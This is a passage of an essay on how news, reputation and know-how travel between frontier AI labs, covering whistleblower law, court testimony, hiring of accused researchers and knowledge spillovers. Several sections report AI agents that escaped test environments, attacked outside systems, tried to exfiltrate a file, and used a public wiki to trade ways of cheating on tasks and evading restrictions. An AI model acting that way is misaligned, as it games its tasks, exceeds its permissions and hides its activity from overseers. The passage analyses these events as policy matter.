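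If the evaluator with the shortened test has good reason to think that her lab has broken its framework, she can tell California's attorney general. She can also use an anonymous internal channel. Large developers must provide one, and its reports must normally reach the directors every quarter. If the lab punishes her and she sues, she needs to show only that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without her report.

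SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells a journalist or a friend at another lab. It also leaves out contractors, whom labs often use to test models. LawAI points out that it doesn't protect relatives either, which discourages people from reporting in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit could cost it more. So the law helps employees report to the state, and other labs learn what was reported only if the state acts or publishes something.

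California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which his office describes as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents and has published a detailed technical report. No court has yet tested the allegations. If a state with subpoena powers has trouble getting the details, an Anthropic employee is unlikely to learn more just by talking to a friend at OpenAI.

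Court cases can also force people to talk about one another. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, Murati testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré. Her testimony is close to the evaluator's story, in that a senior insider described an attempt to get around a safety check. She also faced a penalty for perjury if she lied.

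Other witnesses spoke more generally. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former board member, described a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Khaleej Times reports that Shivon Zilis, another former board member, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without properly informing the board.

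Trials are a slow and unreliable source of news about a lab. Murati testified more than a year after leaving OpenAI, when ChatGPT was already more than three years old. What the public learned depended on what the lawyers chose to ask in a dispute about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Most disputes between labs never reach a jury.

### How much of it is true?

People who pass on bad news about a lab often stand to gain from it, as Musk and OpenAI's leaders both did at the trial. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk didn't understand AI and had once stormed around a table at him so angrily that Brockman expected to be hit, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. The judge said that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. They rejected Musk's claims (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against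 OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't show which of the stories about Altman or Musk were accurate.

Murati's testimony is more credible than most because parts of it favored Altman, against her apparent interest as the head of a rival lab. She said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to explain more fully why it was removing him.

Rumours about labs have also been wrong without anyone obviously meaning harm. When the board removed Altman, press reports suggested that alarm about Q* had played a part. Toner testified that there was no single cause, and the pattern she described concerned his candour and his attitude to the board. Q* did exist, but it probably wasn't a reason for his removal. People who knew about the project from friends might have found the reports more convincing.

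Claims that others can test are safer to rely on than claims they can't, such as a story about what a manager said in a meeting. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so readers may doubt its motives, but anyone with access to the same model can try to repeat the test.

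### Did rival staff know first in 2026?

The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of whether news travels between labs through personal ties, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved for months before the public knew. But OpenAI's staff couldn't have told friends at other labs about the attack on Hugging Face at first, because the company didn't discover it until days afterwards. This is according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that several non-profits have brought against five AI companies.

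From May 2026 OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, an old German wiki for programmers, as a message board where they swapped ways to cheat on tasks and get round restrictions. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* cites people familiar with the matter who say OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept quiet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, thinks they knew before the Hugging Face attack in July, partly because visitors from OpenAI's network addresses looked at the wiki just before the activity stopped.

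So for at least several weeks some of OpenAI's staff knew something worth passing on, but it seems to have come out another way. Two researchers from outside the big labs, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents in late August while searching the internet for signs of such behaviour. None of these accounts mentions anyone at a rival lab who already knew. That is weak evidence that nobody did, since a person who had heard in confidence would have little reason to tell a reporter. But a rumour common among safety researchers would probably have reached these two, who were looking for exactly this.

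Events at other labs also suggest that staff were not warning one another in the spring. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. According to the non-profits' complaint, reports that labs were investigating dozens and then thousands of such events came after the Hugging Face attack. If staff had been sharing warnings, some of these investigations would probably have started sooner.

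A warning inside OpenAI did not travel far either. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they thought nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time. Gossip is supposed to spread news of almost exactly this kind of breach, but the emails became public only in late September, when the New York Times saw them.

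Employees eventually talked, but to reporters and anonymously. The press may be a more important channel than friends at other labs, because a newspaper reaches every lab on the same day and its reporters can ask for the emails, which a friend usually can't. It works less well as a warning, since the story appeared more than two months after the attack.

Even staff who knew about the wiki might not have thought it was their duty to speak up. OpenAI said afterwards that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026). Without a clear standard, people who keep quiet may not feel that they are covering anything up.

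### If AI systems speed up the research

Shlegeris expects the advantage of insiders to shrink for a while and then grow. Competition now pushes labs to release their models quickly, so outsiders know roughly what the labs can do. A lab whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might pull so far ahead that it no longer needed to release anything and could keep its best models for internal use. He thinks that gossip might then stop. Two months of private knowledge would also matter far more then, because much more would happen in two months.

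He mentions opposing forces, such as regulation and pressure from employees, especially after a public incident. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. OpenAI says that it is finalising contracts with outside assessors who will work within the company. If they are free to choose what to look at, they could see things that no rival's staff would hear about. METR's experience with the Hugging Face attack is not reassuring. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week and gave its researchers only a few days in the office.

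Automation would also leave fewer employees with information to pass on. If AI systems run most of a lab's experiments and safety tests, fewer employees will see when someone cuts a test short. Other AI systems could read the records instead, but METR tried that in its investigation and found its AI analysis "very credulous". The analysis often accepted the rogue agents' own explanations of what they were doing.

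## Does a bad reputation cost a lab or a researcher anything?

News of a breach deters nobody unless people act on it, for example by refusing to hire the researcher responsible or by leaving the lab.

### Fired and hired on the same evening

On 14 January 2026 Mira Murati announced on X that Thinking Machines Lab had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its co-founder and chief technology officer. An hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired him and his colleagues Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, The Information reports.

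The two companies gave different accounts. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a memo from Simo to OpenAI's staff. Simo wrote that Zoph had warned Murati on the Monday that he might leave, and that Murati had then fired him. "We do not share these concerns," Simo wrote, adding that OpenAI had been working on the hire for several weeks.

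The allegations against Zoph remain in dispute. A source close to Thinking Machines told Wired that he had shared confidential information with competitors. Wired could not verify this with Zoph, according to a passage quoted by the technology writer Siegler. *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, by Woo and Palazzolo, cites a source who attributed his dismissal to poor performance and speaking with competitors. According to The Independent, Zoph says the company cited neither performance problems nor unethical conduct when it dismissed him. None of these accounts mentions a finding by a court or an outside investigator.

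Zoph left OpenAI on 19 June, and WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) found no public explanation. On 26 August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice-president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). A Google spokesperson welcomed his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training (Cadena 3, *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*). The Next Web said that nobody involved was doing anything unusual for the field.

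Two of the richest labs hired, within eight months, a man whom a third lab had dismissed. The accusation reached every lab almost at once, so slow gossip can't explain why it had so little visible effect. The rivals did not treat another company's judgment as binding.

The case can't show that labs tolerate misconduct, because outsiders don't know whether there was any. If the accusation was wrong, OpenAI and Google were right to ignore it, and ignoring unproven claims protects people from false rumours. Thinking Machines and OpenAI weren't neutral either, since Murati was losing three senior people and Simo was gaining them. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising. Labs in that position will tend to disagree about a departing employee whatever he did.

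Outsiders also can't rule out that the accusation hurt Zoph, since they don't know what he earned or which offers he didn't get. But Metz and Schoenholz, who moved with him and whom nobody had accused, got their jobs on the same day and reported to him. Part of the reason is that experienced people are scarce. The Next Web says the same few hundred people largely staff the frontier labs, and very few of them have trained a frontier model from start to finish.

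### Advisers and police officers who found new jobs

Two other occupations have records good enough to show how often employers overlook a bad history. In the United States, anyone can look up a financial adviser's disciplinary record. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to examine what happens to advisers after misconduct.

Egan and colleagues followed about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in a database run by FINRA, a self-regulatory body authorised by Congress to protect investors. They counted only six of FINRA's 23 categories of disclosed events as misconduct, including criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. By this measure, 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct.

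Employers were fairly strict with financial advisers who committed misconduct. About half of these advisers were no longer in the same job the next year, compared with 19% of other advisers. The gap remained when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and at the same time. But 44% of the offenders who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. So roughly 72 of every 100 offenders were still in the industry a year later, about 50 in the same job and 22 in a new one.

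The offenders' careers did suffer. They spent longer out of work than other advisers who changed jobs, and their new firms paid less and were less popular. These firms also employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to fire anyone for new offences. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct", and suggest that such firms rely on customers who don't know they can check an adviser's record. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

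The same could happen among AI labs. If one lab became known for cutting its safety tests short, it would attract managers who wanted to work that way, and evaluators who objected would go elsewhere. Reputation would then change who works at each lab without improving the worst one.

Grunwald and Rappaport, in *The Wandering Officer*, studied 98,000 full-time police officers at almost 500 agencies in Florida over about thirty years. Of officers who had just been fired, 17% found another full-time police job in the state, compared with 39% of officers who left a job with no firing on their record. Fired officers also took longer to find work and tended to end up at smaller agencies with less money.

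The comparison is imperfect because some of those who left voluntarily had retired, but leaving out everyone over fifty produced much the same pattern. The records also give only a general reason for each firing.

The penalty did not last. Of the officers who had been fired, worked for another agency and then left it, 43% found a new police job, a slightly higher share than among officers who had never been fired. Grunwald and Rappaport suspect that agencies regard such officers as having redeemed themselves. Selection probably plays a part too, because everyone in this group had already persuaded one agency to hire them after a firing. If AI labs behaved like this, once one lab hired a dismissed researcher, the others would stop holding the dismissal against him.

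Police agencies were probably wrong to relax about hiring fired officers. Grunwald told the Washington Post that fired officers who join another agency tend to be fired about twice as often as other officers (Linderman 2020). Grunwald and Rappaport offer several explanations for why agencies hire them. Some agencies don't find out about the firing, or don't realise how risky such officers are. Others can't afford anyone better, or like tough officers and believe in second chances. Agencies may also escape the consequences of a bad hire, which fall on the public or on the city's general budget.

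The last explanation fits AI safety uncomfortably well. A lab that hires someone who stole code from his last employer has some reason to worry that he might steal from it too. Hiring a manager who cut short a model's biological weapons test poses much less risk to the lab itself, which may even value someone who gets models out on time.

Better information would help only if employers used it. When the Cleveland police hired the officer who later shot twelve-year-old Tamir Rice, they did not review his file from a previous department, where supervisors had doubted that he could make good decisions under stress.

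Outside bodies keep employment histories for advisers and police officers, yet many offenders in both occupations kept working. AI researchers have no such record and are much harder to replace, so it would be surprising if informal reputation alone punished their misconduct more severely than it does in those two occupations.

### Why skill is easier to see than conduct

Employers find it much easier to learn whether a researcher is good at the job, and they quickly act on what they learn. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023) followed people with doctorates from 60 leading American computer science departments by matching more than 40,000 LinkedIn profiles to patent applications and to papers from 80 conferences and two journals. Wu compared researchers who had just published a paper with similar colleagues at the same company who hadn't.

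Among people working outside six giant companies (Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple), publishing a new paper raised the chance of changing employer within a year by 3.5 percentage points, or 27%, which implies a rise from about 13% to 16.5%. The chance of moving to one of the six giants rose by about half.

Patents provide another test. About a quarter of the papers from industry match a patent application from around the same time, which suggests that the employer thinks the idea is valuable. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so rivals can't see them at first. Researchers with a matching application were initially less likely to leave than those whose papers had none, but they became more likely to leave once the applications were public. Over three years they were 13% more likely to change employer and 35% more likely to move to one of the giants. They were the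 same people as before, and the main change was that rivals could see the applications.

Wu estimates that computer scientists would produce about 5% more innovation if papers and patents became public at the same time, because the best people would reach the most productive companies sooner. Her data mostly come from before the current race between AI labs, which now publish less. But the data show that employers can react strongly to news about a stranger when they trust it and stand to gain from it.

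News about conduct is rarely easy to check or widely shared. A paper carries its authors' names and a date, other people can check it, and its authors want it to be read. A researcher who cuts a safety test short is unlikely to advertise it, and the employer may not want to publicize it either, because the story would embarrass the company too.

California law gives employers some reason to be careful about what they say about former employees. Section 1050 of the state's Labor Code makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job, and the employee can sue for triple damages. Truthful references are lawful, and the state's Civil Code protects an employer who says, without malice, whether it would rehire someone. A company's lawyers may still advise it to confirm only the dates of employment.

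The stated reason for a dismissal can also be nearly useless to a future employer. Grunwald and Rappaport describe a New York officer who shot and killed a woman in a struggle over his gun, fled, and got rid of the weapon. His department recorded the reason for his dismissal as "failure to safeguard a weapon". An employer would learn even less from a phrase such as "unethical conduct", which could cover almost anything.

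Good conduct would be easier to make visible than bad conduct, because the people involved would help. Labs mostly publish safety reports in the company's name, but they could name the people who designed the tests, the manager who approved the release, and anyone who objected. Evaluators could then show their reports to future employers, as researchers do with their papers. Managers would know that their names would stay on any release they rushed, which might also deter bad conduct without anyone having to accuse them.

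A register of proven misconduct would cover people who never sign a report, but its value would depend on who kept it. If labs could make the entries, OpenAI might have recorded a "breach of trust" against the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026, who say they were doing their jobs. Labs could then use the register to punish the people most likely to warn others. An independent body would need time to hear both sides, and people in this field can change jobs overnight.

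### When rivals criticised xAI

A bad reputation ought to stay with a lab for longer than with a researcher, who can change jobs. The best test of whether rivals' disapproval changes a lab's behaviour began in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, days after Grok had been posting antisemitic messages on X.

Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. He said he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of safety documentation reckless. He acknowledged problems with other labs' release practices, including Anthropic's, but argued that those labs at least did something to assess safety and document their findings. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities,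 but xAI had not published the results.

This was an easy case for informal enforcement, because the breach was as visible as Google's had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the critics were experts who spoke under their own names. About six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a final version of its risk management framework. It had missed its own May deadline for the framework.

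Criticism wasn't xAI's only reason to act. At the end of July, it had said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to prepare both kinds of document. The criticism may have sped up work that xAI had to do anyway.

Rivals' disapproval has had little effect on xAI beyond the model card. The company raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026, and it was still among the companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment in July 2026. Writing a model card is a much smaller concession than delaying a launch, and their disapproval has yet to make xAI delay one.

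### Resigning in protest

Staff who leave a lab can hurt it more than critics at other labs can. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team, and both left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and OpenAI broke the team up.

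Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the other safety staff who left that year, refused to sign OpenAI's departure agreement, even though he could have lost shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI made some concessions. Later that month, it created a board safety committee that included Sam Altman. It also dropped its threat to cancel former employees' shares, though a news story about the contracts influenced that decision as much as the resignations did. But it did not restore the team, and in October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion.

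Resignation has another weakness as a punishment. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave. Leike's move helped Anthropic and left OpenAI with one fewer senior person to argue for safety. If the remaining staff care less about safety, each departure makes it easier for the lab to break its next promise.

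A threat that nearly everyone will leave at once works much better. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless Altman was reinstated. The board gave way within days. The staff therefore had the power to discipline the people in charge of a frontier lab, and they used it to reverse the board's attempt to punish Altman.

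In 2026 several people resigned over their employer's conduct. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, left in March over its contract with the US military. She thought the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February with a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions.

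Hitzig and Kalinowski each named the decision they objected to, so other people could judge it. Sharma's letter was much harder to act on because it didn't identify a particular breach. None of the three publicly complained that a lab had skipped a promised test or hidden an incident. Advertisements and military contracts are public, so an employee can object to them without revealing a secret. Someone who resigns over a shortened test has to choose between breaking her duty of confidence and leaving without explaining why.

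Customers reacted to the military contract faster than staff did. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on the day after the announcement as on the day before. OpenAI amended the contract's terms on surveillance within days, before Kalinowski left. A figure for one day doesn't show how many customers stayed away, but it is better evidence that a bad reputation harms a lab than anything that followed the criticism of xAI. The reaction came from members of the public who had read the news, and friendships between labs had little to do with it.

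### Is Anthropic's success in hiring a reward for good behaviour?

A good reputation can also bring benefits a lab would fear losing. Anthropic has the best safety grade and has attracted far more people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than it has lost to them. If researchers were joining because of its conduct, the other labs would have a strong reason to copy that conduct.

But Anthropic was also a good investment. According to Axios, top researchers weigh money and computing power against a company's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. All four could have favoured Anthropic at once. It was also smaller than OpenAI for much of this period, so its shares had more room to rise.

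Some of the evidence points to reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered pre-IPO shares, so the shares alone can't explain why people moved so much more often from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Anthropic also kept most of its staff in 2025 while Meta was making enormous offers, even though Amodei refused to match them. But a researcher who turned down Meta may only have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more.

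Other evidence suggests that people move for money. Almost as many people left Google DeepMind for Meta as for Anthropic, although Meta has no comparable reputation for safety. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines had "more to do with money than otherwise". Some people were apparently getting "insane packages" to return to OpenAI.

Even if reputation does attract researchers, they may be responding to Anthropic's general image and paying little attention to its particular promises. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause during a period when it was still the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind. Recruits could reasonably reply that they were choosing the best lab available, since Anthropic's rivals had weakened their commitments too. But if recruits only compare labs with one another, every lab could lower its standards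 as long as it didn't fall behind the others.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will make it easier to separate the two explanations. New recruits now receive shares at a public price, as they do at Google and Meta. If Anthropic keeps hiring researchers from its rivals at the same rate with similar pay, reputation will look like a larger part of the explanation.

### Why labs can't agree on a blacklist

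Labs could make a bad reputation much more damaging to a researcher by agreeing not to hire anyone who had broken a norm. In the United States, such an agreement would probably be illegal.

In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of these companies not to cold-call each other's employees. The Department considered the agreements illegal in themselves, so it would not have had to prove that they harmed anyone. The companies settled the same day and accepted a five-year ban on making similar agreements. About 64,000 workers brought their own lawsuit, and in 2015 a judge approved a settlement in which Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million.

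The workers' lawsuit showed how well personal ties had enforced the arrangement. In 2007 Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and a member of Apple's board, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Google promptly fired the recruiter. As with the hotel managers in Sydney, the norm held because it saved the companies money, and other people bore the cost.

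A pact against people who break safety norms would have a better motive, but courts don't always accept a good motive as an excuse. In the 1930s members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers and manufacturers, refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Guild argued that it was only protecting its members from piracy. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if the copying was illegal too. AI labs would be doing roughly the same thing if they jointly refused to hire people suspected of taking trade secrets.

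A lab acting alone may still turn down a candidate because of what his former colleagues say, or announce that it won't hire anyone whom a court has found to have stolen secrets. The legal risk starts when several labs decide together, or exchange names in a way that suggests they have. But a lab has a strong reason not to refuse alone, because it loses a good researcher and another lab can hire him.

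Public authorities can get around the problem. FINRA keeps its register of advisers with the backing of Congress, and each firm then decides whom to hire. Connecticut goes further by banning its police agencies from hiring officers whom another agency has fired. AI labs would probably need similar help from a legislature before they could safely keep a shared register or agree not to hire people whom another lab has fired.

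## How do job moves spread capabilities between rivals?

Job moves spread capabilities as well as gossip, because a lab that hires a rival's researcher also gets what that person knows. This is one reason few labs turn down a strong candidate over a doubtful reputation. Research on other industries shows fairly clearly that people take ideas with them when they change firms. It is much harder to tell how much this explains why the frontier labs stay so close in capability.

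### What people know and can't write down

Some of a researcher's knowledge consists of algorithmic insights short enough to explain over dinner. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people build by doing the work and find hard to write down. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argues that this difference explains why technology companies still cluster together when anyone can read about a new discovery online. Tacit knowledge passes best through the people who have it, so companies that want it need to be near them.

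A paper on a new training method might give the recipe, but it probably leaves out the settings that failed, the early signs that a run was going wrong, and the improvements that disappeared when the team tried a larger model. Someone who worked on those runs remembers much of this, and can save her next employer months of failed experiments without taking any files.

Algorithmic insights vary enormously in size, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND. Some are ways of wording prompts that take a few sentences to explain, while others are training systems that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A recruit can't memorise that much code, but she may well remember how the system works and how to build another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable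 an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism behind the Transformer changed the whole field, yet it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

By one estimate, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power as its rival to get the same result. Hiring someone who can bring those methods up to date would save the lab a great deal of hardware.

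### Ideas follow inventors

Patents offer some of the best evidence on this because they name their inventors and list the earlier patents they build on. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) matched each patent by an inventor who later changed firms with another from the same year and technical field, then compared how often the hiring firm cited the two before and after the move. Hiring firms were already citing their future recruits unusually often, so counting only citations after the move would have overstated the effect of hiring.

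After the move, the hiring firm's yearly citations to each of the recruit's old patents rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396, or from one for every 71 patents to one for every 25. Singh and Agrawal estimate the increase at about 202% after allowing for changes in how often the firm cited similar inventions. *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), the published version of their paper, reports 219%.

Almost half of the increase came from the recruits themselves, who kept building on their own earlier work. Inventors at the new firm who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only a third, and the recruit's own role stayed large over time. The firms had largely gained access to one person's knowledge, and their other staff learned less than the phrase "learning by hiring" suggests. A frontier lab that recruits a rival's post-training expert may therefore lose much of the benefit when the expert leaves.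 This could happen often, given how soon Schulman left Anthropic and Zoph left OpenAI.

Citations are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them and firms may hire people in fields they were about to enter anyway. These figures show that firms make far more use of a published idea after hiring the person who had it, but they can't show how secrets spread, because patents are public.

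Ideas also flow back to the firm that lost the employee. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, by Corredoira and Rosenkopf, finds that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their staff. A plausible reason is that former colleagues stay friends after the move. If AI labs are similar, OpenAI learns about Anthropic's work when it loses staff to Anthropic, even though far more people move in that direction than the other way.

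How much a firm learns from a recruit also depends on what its staff already know. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones, and found that firms learned more when the recruit's expertise was far from their own. Staff may also resist a newcomer's methods when their own fit tightly together, according to research described in Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*. On this evidence, a move between OpenAI and Anthropic, which do similar work, may transfer less knowledge than Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent.

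### California's accident and Michigan's mistake

Gilson compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which declined while Silicon Valley kept growing. AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the difference to culture. Engineers in Silicon Valley often changed jobs and took their know-how with them, while those on Route 128 expected to spend their careers at one company. In the 1970s, Silicon Valley's electronics firms lost more than 35% of their staff each year, according to a passage from Saxenian that Singh and Agrawal quote. Even OpenAI's turnover, at perhaps 21%, is fairly low by that standard.

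Gilson thinks the law helped shape the culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, under a rule from the 1870s that had nothing to do with technology. Each company would like to hire freely from its rivals while keeping its own staff, so each has a reason to use non-competes even if all of them would be better off without any. California's rule happened to solve this problem, which the companies would have struggled to solve themselves, by preventing all of them from enforcing non-competes.

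On this account, a lab loses secrets when staff leave but gains other labs' secrets when it hires, so the whole group advances faster. That may raise the companies' combined value without being good for safety. Gilson also warns that other regions might not benefit from copying California, because companies have less reason to invent things if departing staff will take the benefits with them.

Comparing two regions can't rule out other differences between them as the cause. Michigan provides a better test because it began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by mistake. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) compared inventors there with inventors elsewhere before and after the change, allowing for changes in the car industry. Enforcement reduced job-changing, most sharply among inventors whose skills were specific to their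 firm or who worked in narrow technical fields.

Many frontier researchers have specialized skills that few employers need, such as training very large models. If California enforced non-competes, moves between labs would probably fall considerably. But the Michigan result concerns how often people move, and it doesn't show how much knowledge stays within a firm when its employees stay.

### Engineers who swap know-how

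People can also pass on know-how without changing jobs. In *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), the economist Eric von Hippel described how this worked at American steel minimills, small plants that melt down scrap. An engineer with a problem would call someone he knew at a competing firm, who would help if the information wasn't vital to his own employer and would expect help in return later.

Von Hippel also worked out when such trades benefit the firms. Suppose two rivals each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth R to a firm whether or not its rival has it, and being the only one to have it is worth an extra ΔR. A firm that keeps its secret gets R + ΔR. If they swap, each has both pieces but exclusive use of neither, so each gets 2R. Swapping is therefore better for both when R is greater than ΔR. Either firm would do better still by taking the other's know-how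 without giving anything back, which is worth 2R + ΔR. The practice therefore depends on engineers who expect to need one another again.

At a frontier lab, ΔR is probably large for a new training method, so researchers who value their jobs will not tell their friends about it. ΔR should be small for a test of whether a model is deceiving its testers, since customers rarely choose a model because its maker has the only such test. Researchers who followed the steelmakers' rule would therefore trade safety methods freely and guard capabilities, which is roughly what the public would want. Shlegeris's friends in the labs seem to behave this way, since they mostly tell him what their employers would approve of.

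### What companies gain from AI recruits

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure what companies gain by hiring AI staff from one another. They identified roughly 1.2 million people in AI work by searching for keywords in the job titles and descriptions of about 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023. They then traced moves into 3,502 listed American companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI staff from elsewhere.

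Wang and colleagues scored each company by the average share of staff doing AI work at the firms its AI recruits came from. A company that took half its AI recruits from a firm where 2% of staff did AI work, and half from a firm where 4% did, would score 3%. Companies with higher scores had higher sales for a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The relationship was still positive when the researchers used differences between states in the enforcement of non-competes to test whether it was causal.

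The spillover was small, at around 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% in earlier studies of ordinary IT staff. But AI staff make up only about 0.2% of the workforce and IT staff about 2%. Wang and colleagues argue that, relative to these shares, the spillover from AI staff is two to three times as large.

The gains came mainly from recruits whose old employers were "flat" (had few layers of management) or ran many experiments. Recruits from other AI-intensive companies brought little or nothing. But Wang and colleagues measure flatness by dividing a company's total staff by its number of management levels, and they recognise at most twelve levels. A company with 120,000 staff and twelve levels would score 10,000, while a start-up with 50 staff and five levels would score 10. The result may therefore partly mean that people who leave very large companies bring more with them.

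Neither Li and colleagues' maps nor the set of 3,502 companies includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Sales would in any case be a poor measure of how much a lab's models improved after it hired someone.

### Secrets at a San Francisco party

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known claim about leaks from frontier labs in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a spy who wanted the labs' key ideas could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no vetting, he said, and a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million. He thought these ideas could be worth as much to China as ten to a hundred times more computing power, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

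Aschenbrenner doesn't name a secret that got out at a party. He was also campaigning for much stricter security with government help, so he had reason to stress the danger. But security specialists share some of his concern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mostly around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, who consistently ranked human sources as the highest-priority threat. They were especially concerned about staff who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation. RAND's list of techniques includes elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly chat so that the other person gives away more than they realise.

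The experts also rated 44 ways of stealing insights by how much skill and money each would take. They thought an amateur could use only a few of them, including getting insights from former employees. These ratings are informed opinion, and nobody has counted how often such leaks happen.

Some people doubt that the labs have many secrets worth stealing, because rivals would soon work them out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that competed with the leading American models on several benchmarks, four months after OpenAI released o1. If rivals catch up this fast, a researcher who changes labs tells her new colleagues only what they would have discovered within months.

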